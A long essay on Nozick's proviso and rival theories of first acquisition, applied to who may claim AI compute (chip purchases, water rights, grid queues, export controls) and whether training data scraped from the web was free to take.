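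In a third case, someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes the whole supply. At first nobody is worse off, because nobody else would have found it. But as the years pass, it becomes more likely that someone would have, and Nozick thought this might justify a limit on the finder's right, such as on leaving the substance to his heirs. He applied the same idea to patents. Without the inventor, others wouldn't have had the invention straight away, but someone would probably have thought of it eventually, so a patent should last about as long as that would have taken. Anyone who invents the same thing independently should be free to use and sell it, though he might have to prove that he did so.

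The condition also continues to apply after the first taking. Suppose a desert has five waterholes, each with a different owner who acquired it fairly, and a trader buys all five. Every sale was voluntary, but the trader can now charge travellers what he likes. Nozick argued that if a person may not take all the drinkable water in the world, he may not buy it all either, and that owners may not get round the limit by acting together. He called this the "historical shadow" of the proviso on every later title. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, gives a reason to expect something like this on any theory of just transfer. Buying and selling pass on titles but can't create them, so the trader's claim to the waterholes can't be better than the claims he bought.

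Nozick doubted that a buyer would often acquire the whole supply, because the remaining owners can raise their prices as he buys more. To avoid this, he would need something like simultaneous secret bids. An accident is more likely to leave one owner with the whole supply. If every other waterhole dries up, the owner of the last one can no longer charge whatever he likes, even though he did nothing wrong. This doesn't mean that he acquired it unjustly. Nozick added that it would be different if the owner had taken special precautions to keep his waterhole from drying up, presumably because without them there would be no water for anyone.

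Nozick found it hard to keep calling the waterhole the owner's "property" without reservation, and he wrote that someone who breaks the condition at the start, and compensates nobody, has acquired the thing illegitimately. Other philosophers have interpreted the limit more mildly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a just owner whose holdings later leave others too badly off owes them compensation but need not give up what he has. According to Rodgers (2021), in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, Mack thinks the waterhole remains the owner's, just as a knife does even though he may not stick it in anyone's chest. The travellers get their water on either view, but the difference would matter if they wanted a share of the waterhole itself.

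### What if somebody else had taken it?

Cohen's main objection was that Nozick considered only one alternative to the taking, in which the thing stays open to everyone. He imagined two people, A and B, who live off the same open land. Cohen used letters for the amounts they produce, and the numbers here are only illustrative. While the land stays open, each gets 10 bushels of wheat a year. Then A takes the land and hires B. A organises the work well and output rises, so A gets 18 bushels and B gets 11. But B would have been an even better organiser, and if B had taken the land and hired A, B would have got 20 bushels and A 15.

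| | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The land stays open to both | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A takes the land | 18 | 11 | 29 |
| B takes the land | 15 | 20 | 35 |

On Nozick's test, A's taking is acceptable because B gets 11 bushels instead of 10. The 20 bushels that B could have had make no difference. Cohen asked why B should have to accept what amounts to "first come, first served". B might have held back from taking the land out of consideration for A, in which case A gains by being more ruthless.

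Other versions of the example look worse for Nozick. Suppose B is such a good organiser that if he had taken the land, he would have got 21 bushels and A, as his employee, would have got 19. Both would have done better than they do with A as owner, but A's taking still passes the test, and A may keep B from taking over. Or suppose A can't organise anything, and B plans all the work for the same 11 bushels. A still gets 18, despite contributing nothing except the claim to own the land. Cohen also noted that counting bushels ignores what B loses by spending his days under A's orders.

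A defender of Nozick could reply that B has lost only a chance to acquire the land, and that Nozick had a reason for not counting such losses. If they counted, the argument about the valley would apply again and perhaps nobody could acquire anything. This seems to happen in the example. If nobody may end up worse off than under any of the alternatives, A may not take the land, because B could have had 20 bushels instead of 11, and B may not take it, because A could have had 18 instead of 15. The land would then stay open, which is worse for both of them.

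Cohen accepted something close to this conclusion. He thought that somebody would always do better under some other reasonable arrangement, not just under absurd ones such as making everyone the slave of the tallest person. No economic system, capitalist or otherwise, could then pass a suitably strong test of this kind, so he concluded that we should stop judging whole systems this way. His objection therefore doesn't give us a better proviso, but it does seem to show that B's one extra bushel is a poor justification for A's eight.

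The two philosophers also started from different assumptions about the land. Nozick assumed that it belonged to nobody. If A and B had owned it jointly instead, A couldn't have taken it without B's agreement, even if B would gain. Cohen compared them to two people who own a house together. One of them may not section off a third of it for himself against the other's will, even if the remaining two thirds are worth more than the other's share of the whole. B could have used the right to refuse to bargain for much more than 11 bushels.

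Cohen complained that Nozick never argued for his assumption that resources start out unowned. But Nozick had pointed out, as Epstein did later, that believers in collective ownership need an argument too. Cohen also acknowledged that if people needed everyone's permission to use anything, owning their own bodies and abilities wouldn't be worth much.

### Equal shares

Left-libertarians try to avoid both problems. They hold that each person fully owns himself, as Nozick thought, but that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian* (Otsuka 2006) describes a version from Steiner's early work, in which people may take unowned things as long as everyone can have a share they wouldn't want to swap for anybody else's. In Cohen's example, A and B might each take half the land. B could then farm alone, or agree to work with A on better terms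 than 11 bushels.

The best argument for equal shares is that neither of them made the land, so neither has a better claim to it. The rule also lets people keep whatever they produce from their own share, so it doesn't punish hard work. Otsuka thinks its main difficulty is that equal shares don't give people equally good lives. Someone with a serious disability may need far more resources to live as well as his neighbour, but he gets no more under this rule. The rule is also hard to apply, because the first taker has to know how many people to divide by, including those who haven't been born yet.

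Otsuka's own proviso is more demanding. A person may acquire unowned resources only if everyone else can acquire an equally advantageous share, meaning one that lets them reach the same level of welfare. A disabled person could therefore claim a larger share. People may still end up unequal if they make different choices. If Adrian and Bruce start with equally advantageous shares, and Adrian works and saves while Bruce relaxes on the beach, Otsuka would let Adrian keep the wealth he builds up.

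Libertarians usually object that taking part of what someone earns violates their ownership of themselves. Otsuka replies that this objection would hold for a woman who wove clothes entirely from her own hair, but a farmer also needs land, and she may have acquired it only on condition that she shares the harvest. He also describes an island where disabled people own the beaches and everyone else owns the farmland. The farmers give them food in exchange for using the beaches, so the disabled people can live well without forcing anyone to help them.

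The arrangement depends on the farmers wanting to go to the beach. Otsuka admits that if they want nothing beyond their own subsistence, the disabled will go hungry unless the farmers choose to help or someone forces them to. A more general difficulty is that a taker would have to know a lot about other people's welfare before acquiring anything. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality* (2003), a blog post about Otsuka's theory, pointed out that an absolute standard would be much easier to apply. It also suggested that his compromise gives egalitarians nearly everything they want and libertarians almost nothing.

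### Leaving people enough to live their own lives

Fabian Wendt, a political philosopher, defends an absolute standard, which he calls the sufficiency proviso. Roughly, property claims are justified only if other people have enough resources to pursue projects of their own. His best argument is that enabling people to pursue projects is also the reason for having property. Anyone who claims property because he needs it to carry out his plans should accept that others need some as well. In Cohen's example, A could keep the land if 11 bushels were enough for B to live on and pursue his own projects, but would owe B more if B needed 12.

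The main difficulty is deciding how much is enough, since a small change in the answer could greatly change what owners owe. The rule also allows a first taker to get a thousand times as much as anyone else, once everyone has enough. And it may require owners to make up a shortage they didn't cause, such as one caused by a drought. Many libertarians would call that a duty of charity rather than a limit on property.

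Mack's *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995) tries to derive a limit on property rights from people's rights over themselves. Rodgers explains the idea with a story about Adam, who owns a magic wand. Whenever Zelda is about to use an unowned object, Adam uses the wand to move the object out of her reach. He never touches her or her belongings, but she can't accomplish anything. Mack argues that a right to one's own abilities would be worth little if others could make them useless in this way. He concludes that owners may not use their property in ways that severely disable other people's capacity to act on the world.

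This test explains quite well what is wrong with monopolising a waterhole, and it doesn't require equal shares. Mack presumes that a working market passes, because it offers people many ways to use their talents. But a monopoly or an effective cartel could defeat that presumption by closing off those options. B, who has only one possible employer, would have some reason to complain even though his income has gone up.

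Mack hoped to avoid detailed comparisons with life before property. He doubted that anyone could make them, and asked, "How many microchips equal a hectare of rice paddy?" It also isn't obvious whether the comparison should be with the world before the last Ice Age or with today's world if everyone's property rights disappeared. Rodgers, who is sympathetic to Mack, thinks Mack can't avoid the comparison entirely. To know whether owners have disabled someone, we need some idea of what he could have done if nobody had owned anything. *The self-ownership proviso: A critique* (2018) makes the more basic objection that owning oneself can't justify a limit of this kind. Zelda, for example, still controls her own body. She lacks access to other things, which self-ownership doesn't obviously give her.

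### Can taking something help the people who come later?

All these conditions treat the people who come later as possible losers, but David Schmidtz argued in *The Institution of Property* (1994) that they usually gain the most. The first people to settle a place must clear it and build everything themselves, while those born there centuries later have roads, shops and doctors. He also argued that leaving a resource open can destroy it. Shepherds who share an open pasture have the same reason to overgraze it as Lueck's fishermen have to overfish the sea. So someone who wants to leave "enough, and as good" for the next generation may have to fence the pasture off.

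Locke had made a similar argument about farming. If a man can live as well from ten acres of enclosed land as from a hundred acres of wild land, he wrote, then by enclosing ten he in effect gives ninety to mankind. The argument holds as long as he leaves the ninety acres alone. But Locke also explained that money gives people a reason to enclose more than they need. A man who fences all hundred acres and sells the surplus hasn't given anyone any land, though others may still benefit from cheaper food.

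Schmidtz's argument seems strong against anyone who thinks that each taking leaves less for everybody else. Its main problem is that private ownership isn't the only way to save a pasture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common property can have rules against overuse, and that some societies have met all their members' needs for thousands of years without private ownership of land. Even where private ownership works best, the argument doesn't settle how much of the gain the first owner should keep. B would be better off after A enclosed the land, but would still have only 11 bushels.

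## Does buying or reserving compute first give a right to it?

Unlike Schmidtz's pasture, which had no owner until somebody fenced it, AI chips belong to their manufacturer from the start. A company with a hundred thousand chips therefore has to defend its holding by saying that it bought them fairly from someone entitled to sell, not that it took them first. Coming first still matters when supplies run short, because an early buyer may get chips, electricity or cooling water that a later one has to do without.

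### What a buyer gets from a seller

Suppose a dealer has a thousand chips left. One company buys them on Monday, and another tries to buy them on Tuesday. The chips belong to the first company, but only because the dealer agreed to sell them to it. If the dealer had decided to wait for the second company, the first would have had no right to complain.

Purchase is in one respect a better defence than first occupancy, because a sale doesn't obviously burden strangers. They already had a duty to leave the dealer's chips alone, and now they owe the same duty to the buyer. But a buyer's title can't be better than the seller's, so checking it means finding out where the seller got the chips and where the seller's suppliers got their materials.

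Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, was running about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could take, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost so far at $6.4 billion.

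Huawei designed these chips, so it can claim to have partly made them as well as paid for what went into them. But it relied on other firms to manufacture them. In 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found a processor made by TSMC inside a 910B, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. If somebody got processors from TSMC by hiding who they were for, that weakens any later claim that depends on the sale, even though TSMC was paid.

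Compute hardware is ultimately made from minerals, such as quartz for the silicon and copper for the wiring, and first occupancy sometimes helps establish a right to these. Under the US General Mining Law of 1872, a prospector who finds valuable minerals on open federal land can stake a claim and hold it against later arrivals. The law originally required the prospector to do at least $100 worth of work on the claim each year. In China, the state owns the minerals, and a mining company needs its permission to extract them.

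Land clearing at Horinger began in October 2023, and satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make way for data centres. Chinese villages own rural land collectively, and the state usually takes it over before granting a company the right to build there for a fixed term. Huawei's claim to the site therefore depends partly on whether the villagers got fair terms, which satellite images can't show. Electricity is different because a data centre uses it as it arrives. Huawei needs a connection and a supplier, but never holds a stock of power it could claim to own.

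If every link had to be free of wrongdoing, nobody would own anything. It seems more reasonable to focus on links that are recent and can be investigated, such as the land at Horinger.

### How much compute the largest owners hold

Epoch AI compares data centres in H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Cottier and Bye estimate Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

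Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022 to Google, about three quarters of it on chips Google designed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of compute has grown while the share held by governments and universities has fallen. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

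Ownership is more concentrated than use, because the big owners rent much of their capacity to AI developers. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors own parts of some data centres and that some companies pledge their chips as security for loans. A lender could therefore end up with chips it never set out to buy.

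How much this matters depends on how much compute determines what a model can do. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) adds that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, but stressed that compute remains an important foundation for AI research and development.

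These remarks fit together, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a laboratory doubles its compute but keeps the same researchers, it progresses about 37% faster (a factor of 2^0.45). If it doubles both, it progresses twice as fast. The exponents are assumed, so the 37% is only illustrative. But a rival that can't get chips will find it harder to catch up, even if the leader's best model took fairly little compute to train.

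### Ordering chips early

Large AI developers and cloud companies order chips long before they need them. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers have made up about half of its data centre revenue since 2024. An order for chips gives the buyer a claim against the manufacturer, but usually against nobody else. If the manufacturer sells the promised chips to a rival who doesn't know about the order, the first buyer can normally sue the manufacturer but can't take the chips from the rival.

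A manufacturer doesn't have to fill orders in the sequence they arrive unless it has promised to. Under the American Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a seller who loses capacity through an unforeseen event must divide what remains among its customers in a way that is "fair and reasonable". The seller may also include regular customers who have no current contract, so it doesn't have to put the earliest order first.

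There is still a decent argument for favouring early buyers. A company that commits money before a factory exists helps to pay for the factory, and some of the chips might never exist without that money. The company is then a little like Nozick's medical researcher, without whose work patients would have had no drug. A buyer who reserves chips with an order it can cancel for free hasn't put money at risk, so it can't use this argument.

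### Water for whoever used it first

Many data centres use water for cooling. In the western United States, a rule called prior appropriation gives priority to whoever first diverted the water and put it to use, and later users may get none. The Colorado Supreme Court applied the rule in *Coffin v. Left Hand Ditch Co.* (1882). A company had carried water out of a creek to farms in another valley, and in a dry year farmers along the creek tore out part of its dam. The court sided with the company because it had used the water first.

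Suppose a farm has had a right to 60 units of a river's water since 1880, a town has had a right to 50 units since 1905, and a data centre has had a right to 30 units since 2025. When the river carries 140 units, everyone gets a full share. When it carries 100, the farm takes its 60 without having to show that it needs the water more than the others do. The town takes the remaining 40, and the data centre gets nothing.

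But the farm has to use the water. Western states limit each right to the amount the holder puts to "beneficial use", such as irrigation, industry or supplying homes. A holder who stops using the water for long enough, five years in many states, can lose the right. A holder can often sell the right, but generally not in a way that harms other users, even those with later dates.

Colorado also lets people reserve a priority date for water before they have built anything, as long as they keep making progress on the project. In 1979 the state's supreme court refused most of the Vidler Tunnel Water Company's request because the company hoped to sell the water to cities but had no firm commitments from them. The court wouldn't let it reserve a date merely to profit from whoever needed the water later.

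Under these conditions, a farmer who fears losing his right may flood a field that doesn't need water. The system also favours people whose ancestors arrived early. That might be tolerable when families have built their lives around their farms, but there is less reason to favour a company that reserved compute last year.

### Waiting for a grid connection

Before a power plant can connect to the American grid, engineers have to study whether the grid can carry its power and what upgrades that would require. Grid operators mostly used to study requests one at a time, in the order they arrived. A place in the queue was cheap, so developers applied for projects they might never build. When one dropped out, the operator often had to redo the studies for those behind it. By the end of 2022, more than 2,000 gigawatts of projects were waiting, more than the combined capacity of every power plant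 in the country.

In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". Operators now study requests in groups, and all requests in a group have equal priority. A developer must normally show that it controls at least 90% of the land it needs and must put down deposits that grow as the study proceeds. It may have to pay a penalty if its withdrawal delays others or raises their costs.

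Those rules cover power plants. Data centres, which the industry classes as large loads, don't yet have an equivalent national rule. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. It asked about quicker studies, who pays for new wires, and special service for customers who can reduce demand when power is short. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders didn't themselves change any operator's rules.

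PJM, which runs the grid across much of the area from New Jersey to Illinois, had a plan to cut power to large loads that came without matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators' proposals covered flexible demand and customers who bring their own generating capacity.

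The rules for data centres are still changing, but an early application alone will probably matter less. The electrical engineer Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, expects that customers who are ready to adjust their demand will get power faster.

### Should idle compute go to somebody else?

Water law and the 2023 grid rule let an early applicant keep its place only if it puts that place to use. The same idea, applied to compute, might let a company keep a large advance order or a block of reserved cloud capacity only if it could show that it had a building and a power connection ready, or a definite job to run. Otherwise the next customer would get the capacity.

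This is easier to justify for a reservation than for chips that a company already owns. Western states generally treat water as belonging to the public, and the grid is a shared network, so it is natural for public bodies to set terms for their use. Chips are private goods that somebody has paid for. But Locke's ban on waste applied to private goods too, including things a person got by barter. Chips don't rot like Locke's plums, but they go out of date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, so a chip that spends two years in a warehouse loses much of its value. On Locke's view, an owner who lets this happen has at least begun to lose his claim to the chip.

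Owners already have a strong reason not to leave chips idle, because they could rent them out. Some chips sit idle by accident. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that a shortage of power could leave the company with chips it couldn't plug in. The harder case is a company that buys capacity to keep it from rivals and would rather lose money than let them use it. A rule against idle reservations would make this tactic more difficult, though whether rivals would have enough capacity is a separate question.

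Such a rule would be hard to enforce after delivery. A company could run pointless programs, just as the farmer floods his field, and inspectors would struggle to judge which computations were worthwhile. The company may also have good reasons to keep spare capacity, for instance in case a data centre fails. It would be simpler to check that a buyer has a building and a power connection before accepting its order. But that check would favour companies that can already afford land and deposits, so it might reduce hoarding without giving newcomers a better chance.

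### When a state decides who may buy

Buyers with enough money and a willing seller still can't always get compute. US export controls forbid companies from selling certain advanced chips, and equipment for making them, to Chinese buyers without a licence. Huawei makes its own chips, but Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 it will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

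Smugglers have got around some of these limits. By Epoch AI's median estimate, they had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In November 2026 the US government and American AI laboratories moved to cut off smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

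A smuggled chip is a hard case for a theory based on free exchange. If its owner sold it willingly and nobody lied, the sale seems to satisfy Nozick's principle of transfer, even though it broke the law. Someone who thinks the state may restrict such sales will say the owner never had a right to sell to that buyer.

The controls also weaken any claim that American companies deserve their chips because they bought them first, since their government stopped some other customers from buying. The companies' purchases are still valid, because the manufacturers agreed to sell and were paid. The exclusion may also be right, if it keeps dangerous capabilities from a hostile state. But then the case for letting American companies hold most of the world's compute rests on security and doesn't depend on when they bought their chips.

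## Was training data free for the first taker?

Developers buy or rent nearly all their chips, so first occupancy hardly applies to compute. It might apply better to training data, much of which they collected from open web pages without asking or paying anyone. A few companies were the first to train large models on those pages, but being first only helps where nobody else already had a claim. The material ranged from books that nobody owns to photographs that somebody was trying to sell.

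### Four kinds of training data

The simplest case is a work in the public domain, such as Jane Austen's *Emma*. Nobody owns the text, so a developer needs no permission to copy it, but copying it first gives the developer no right over it. Copying also leaves the text available to everyone else, unlike a Roman hunter's catching a wild bird, which left one fewer for others. Disputes are more likely over scans. According to *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025), commercial firms handle a large amount of digitised public-domain literature and claim exclusive rights to use it for AI training. A firm that paid to scan a library's books has a fair claim to its own files. But if its contract also stops the library from sharing the scans, the firm controls access to books that nobody owns.

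Most recent writing and art is under copyright, so it has an owner from the start. The UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* traces copyright to the Statute of Anne of 1710, which let authors control who could reproduce their books and so earn a living from them. Putting a story on a website doesn't end this right or make the story free to take.

The scope of the right is less clear. Copyright restricts copying but lets people learn from a work, and countries differ on how to treat AI training. Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* that European Union law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible material for text and data mining unless the owner has objected "by machine-readable means". AI companies in the United States have treated training on any publicly available material as fair use, an exception to copyright, and some copyright holders have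 sued them. Some developers also used pirated books, which led to the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

Some owners give permission in advance, but with conditions. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, describes the GNU General Public License, under which programmers let anyone use and change their code as long as derivative works carry the same licence. Lawyers disagree about whether this condition applies to a model trained on the code. Either way, the code had an owner, and the first company to copy it got only the permission the owner had given to everyone.

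People give a third kind of data to a platform under its terms of service. Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers have answered one another's questions since 2008, sold AI developers access to its users' answers. When contributors complained, the company pointed to a clause in its terms that, on Furendal's account, made the answers its property. This would be a transfer rather than a first taking, so on Nozick's theory it matters whether the users really agreed. They had accepted the terms, but many did so before they or the company had heard of training data. The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* makes the same point about anyone who put work online in those years. It is hard to see how they could have tacitly consented to a use they knew nothing about.

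A company could reply that agreements often cover things neither side foresaw. Someone who sells a field can't demand it back when the buyer finds oil under it. That is a good reply when the seller knew he was giving up the field and was paid for it. But the forum's users were answering strangers' questions for free, and a clause in standard terms is weak evidence that they meant to give the company anything more. The reply is better for posts written since AI training became well known.

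The fourth kind is records of behaviour, such as which links a person clicks and how long she watches a video. The company that runs the app makes these records, so it has the best claim to have created them. The person doesn't own the fact that she clicked. She may still have a privacy complaint, as she would if a stranger followed her around town taking notes, but that complaint doesn't depend on owning anything. Treating the records as her property wouldn't get her much anyway. Furendal notes that one person's data are practically worthless until combined with other people's, and that most users of services for selling personal data can earn only 5 to 15 dollars a month.

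### Copying leaves the original where it was

The case for free taking starts from the fact that copying data, unlike taking land, leaves it available to others. After a developer copies every picture on a photographer's website, the photographer can still sell prints and another developer can copy the same pictures. Gibbard's objection about lost freedom therefore doesn't apply, and copying seems to pass even a strict version of Locke's condition.

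Copying isn't free for whoever runs the website, though. Noroozian and colleagues report that crawlers account for 65% of the most expensive traffic on the sites of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. The bandwidth the foundation needs for downloads of images and other media grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025. A host with these costs has good reason to charge heavy users or slow them down. The costs give it a claim to payment for the use of its servers, but they don't give it a claim to the articles.

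A painter can study other painters and pick up their techniques without owing them a share of what she later sells. The philosopher Shoemaker (2024, *Philosophy & Technology*) used this point against the claim that AI art is theft. Shoemaker imagines a digital artist, David Davidson, who finds that an image generator trained on his work can imitate him in seconds. David might complain that he is losing commissions, that the company profits from his work without paying him, or that he no longer controls what people make in his style.

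Shoemaker answers that weavers also lost work to power looms, and that copyright doesn't exist to prevent such losses. David's other two complaints would apply equally to a human artist who learned from him. If David had a right against every profitable use of his work, it would work like a patent, and artists would need licences from everyone who had influenced them. Shoemaker compares the generator to a Louvre visitor's notes on the heights, materials and curves of the sculptures. The visitor sells the notes to a sculptor, but they contain no copy of any sculpture.

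The comparison leaves out a step, because a developer has to download the pictures before training on them, and those files are copies. Shoemaker thinks this does the artist no wrong, since nobody publishes them. Models can also reproduce some of what they trained on. But the most serious difference is scale. *AI Art is Theft* (2024), by Trystan Goetze, concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft, and Shoemaker thinks the speed and scale of the copying are central to Goetze's case. Shoemaker partly agrees, and compares AI art to an invasive plant, which grows in soil it didn't make, as native plants do, but may crowd them out. Shoemaker would help artists through public funding for the arts and leave copyright unchanged.

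This argument explains fairly convincingly what kind of harm artists suffer. David has lost customers, like the potter in Nozick's example whose rival makes better pots, but he still has his pictures. The argument is less useful to a company that claims control of its data because it came first. If copying is harmless because everyone else can still copy the same thing, the company has no ground for stopping them. It may keep its own files private, as the visitor to the Louvre may keep her notebook, but it can't stop others from copying the same works, just as she can't stop the next visitor from taking notes.

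### Could creators refuse machines but not people?

Anyone who thinks artists should be able to stop AI from training on their work has to explain why artists can't also stop human students from learning from it. James McIntyre addressed this problem in *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026). Bozenhard's *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026) describes and criticises McIntyre's two arguments.

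McIntyre first supposes that creators have very broad rights over their work, similar to patents. A human who learns from the work can appeal to freedom of thought, which usually outweighs the creator's right. An AI model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the creator's right to refuse. McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such broad rights.

Another weakness of the argument is that people use programs to think. A historian who runs a program over ten thousand old newspapers to see when a word came into use is exercising her own freedom of thought, even though the program has none. A developer's engineers and customers could say the same about their use of a model. McIntyre would need to show that their interest in using it is weaker than a reader's interest in reading. That may well be true of a company that wants to sell cheap illustrations,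 but it is harder to believe of a student who uses a model to understand a difficult book.

McIntyre preferred his second argument, which compares a website to an art gallery. A gallery may let people look at the paintings but forbid photography, and a website's owner may likewise admit human readers but forbid crawlers that collect training data. This requires only an owner's ordinary right to set rules for visitors, not a new right over what people learn. Artists can then protect themselves by negotiating with whoever shows their work.

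Bozenhard objects that most artists are in no position to negotiate. They depend on galleries for buyers and reputation, and on large platforms for an audience. A platform can change its rules or train its own models on what people post. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator who leaves Instagram to avoid this may lose most of the people who see her work.

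This objection seems right, and the gallery comparison also helps the first takers, which artists may not like. Someone who took photographs before the gallery put up its sign broke no rule. If a website's right to refuse crawlers is like the gallery's, then a company that copied the site in 2020, before it had a rule against crawlers, did nothing wrong, and the rule would bind only later collectors.

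*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, a law journal article, proposes a right that would let copyright holders control AI training on their works. Such a right would not depend on a website's rules. But some copyright holders are publishers, so some writers would still depend on a company to refuse AI training for them.

Bozenhard argues that people differ from machines in the responsibility they can bear. Critics can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey*, blame a plagiarist, or ask a novelist to justify what she borrowed, but they can't sensibly do any of this to a model. He argues that human creators bear "inspirational responsibility", and that creative life needs it to sustain habits such as giving credit. But people can hold a model's developers responsible for what they chose to copy. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread too widely, but many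 large projects have that problem and nobody thinks of banning them. He also leaves open what property right could follow from his idea.

### Enclosing a commons

These arguments are about the millions of separate works on the web. Williams and Furendal instead treat the web as one shared resource, and compare AI companies to the landowners who enclosed the English commons.

The commons legally belonged to a local lord, but villagers had rights to graze animals, grow food and gather firewood on them. Between roughly 1600 and 1800, enclosure turned this land into private property behind hedges and ditches. Wealthy landowners usually got most of it, and many villagers lost their living and eventually went to work in factories. Williams, who works at the Center for Astrophysics, admits that the villagers had been desperately poor and that some communities agreed to enclosure, but still calls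 it theft. Williams argues that AI makes it possible to do something similar to science and culture.

Furendal argues that AI models draw on all of human culture that anyone has digitised, and that each generation inherits most of that culture from earlier ones. He writes that AI companies are "enclosing what was originally owned collectively". He prefers this argument to one based on individual authorship because it includes people whose posts are worth almost nothing and people who never posted anything.

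The comparison with enclosure fails in one respect, because fences kept villagers' sheep off the land, while training a model on Wikipedia doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Williams concedes that AI companies build something new and, on a narrow view, leave the existing commons untouched, but adds that they still turn common wealth into private gain and that AI damages the communities that maintain the commons. Volunteers who run open-source projects now have to sort through large amounts of poor AI-written code, and Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models. Noroozian and colleagues cite a study which found that activity on Stack Overflow fell 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't officially available.

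If fewer people answer questions in public, everyone eventually loses something, including AI developers. But this harm doesn't depend on how the developer got its data, since a chatbot trained entirely on text its maker had bought would also draw people away from the forum. The forum's contributors have a more personal grievance, because their unpaid answers helped build what replaced them.

Whether using the commons for profit is wrong depends on who owned it. Williams adopts a definition of commons as things that "no one owns and are shared by everyone". If nobody owned the material, a company that used it wronged nobody, just as the woman who carved a stool from driftwood wronged nobody. A charge of theft is hard to support under this definition, because theft requires an owner.

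Joint ownership by everyone would support the charge much better, because an AI company would then have needed everyone's agreement, just as each of Cohen's two house owners needs the other's. But a student who wanted to quote an encyclopedia in an essay would need everyone's agreement too. Locke raised the same problem about people who would starve while waiting for mankind's permission to eat. Furendal also doesn't explain how humanity came to own its culture jointly. Such a right would most likely come from the people who wrote the pages, and most of them gave the public permission only to read them.

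The English commons were between these two extremes. A villager with grazing rights could fatten his own sheep there and sell the wool, within the village's rules, but he couldn't fence the others out. If the web is a commons of this kind, a company may train a model on it and make money, as long as it follows the community's conditions, such as the terms of an open licence, and doesn't stop others from using the same material. On this view, the firm with exclusive scans of public-domain books has enclosed part of the commons, unlike a company that merely copied Wikipedia, which others can still use.

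People can argue that AI companies owe the public something without showing that the companies shut anyone out of the data. Furendal cites Thomas Paine, who proposed in the 1790s to give everyone a sum of money at 21 because private owners had shut them out of land that once belonged to all. That reasoning doesn't carry over easily, since the public can still read the web. Furendal also cites Philippe Van Parijs, who describes the taxes that would pay for a basic income as fees for profiting from what we have all inherited. This argument doesn't require anyone to lose access, and it would apply to drug companies and film studios as well as AI companies. Furendal concludes that the commons argument shows only that the companies should share their gains, not that their ownership should change.

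### Websites begin to refuse

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but the file can't enforce the request. Until 2023 most sites had little reason to make such a request about AI, and they couldn't list OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, because its name wasn't public. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, note that OpenAI announced its support for robots.txt in August 2023, after it had trained its flagship model. They found that the share of pages blocking GPTBot rose from then on, while the share blocking Google's search crawler hardly changed.

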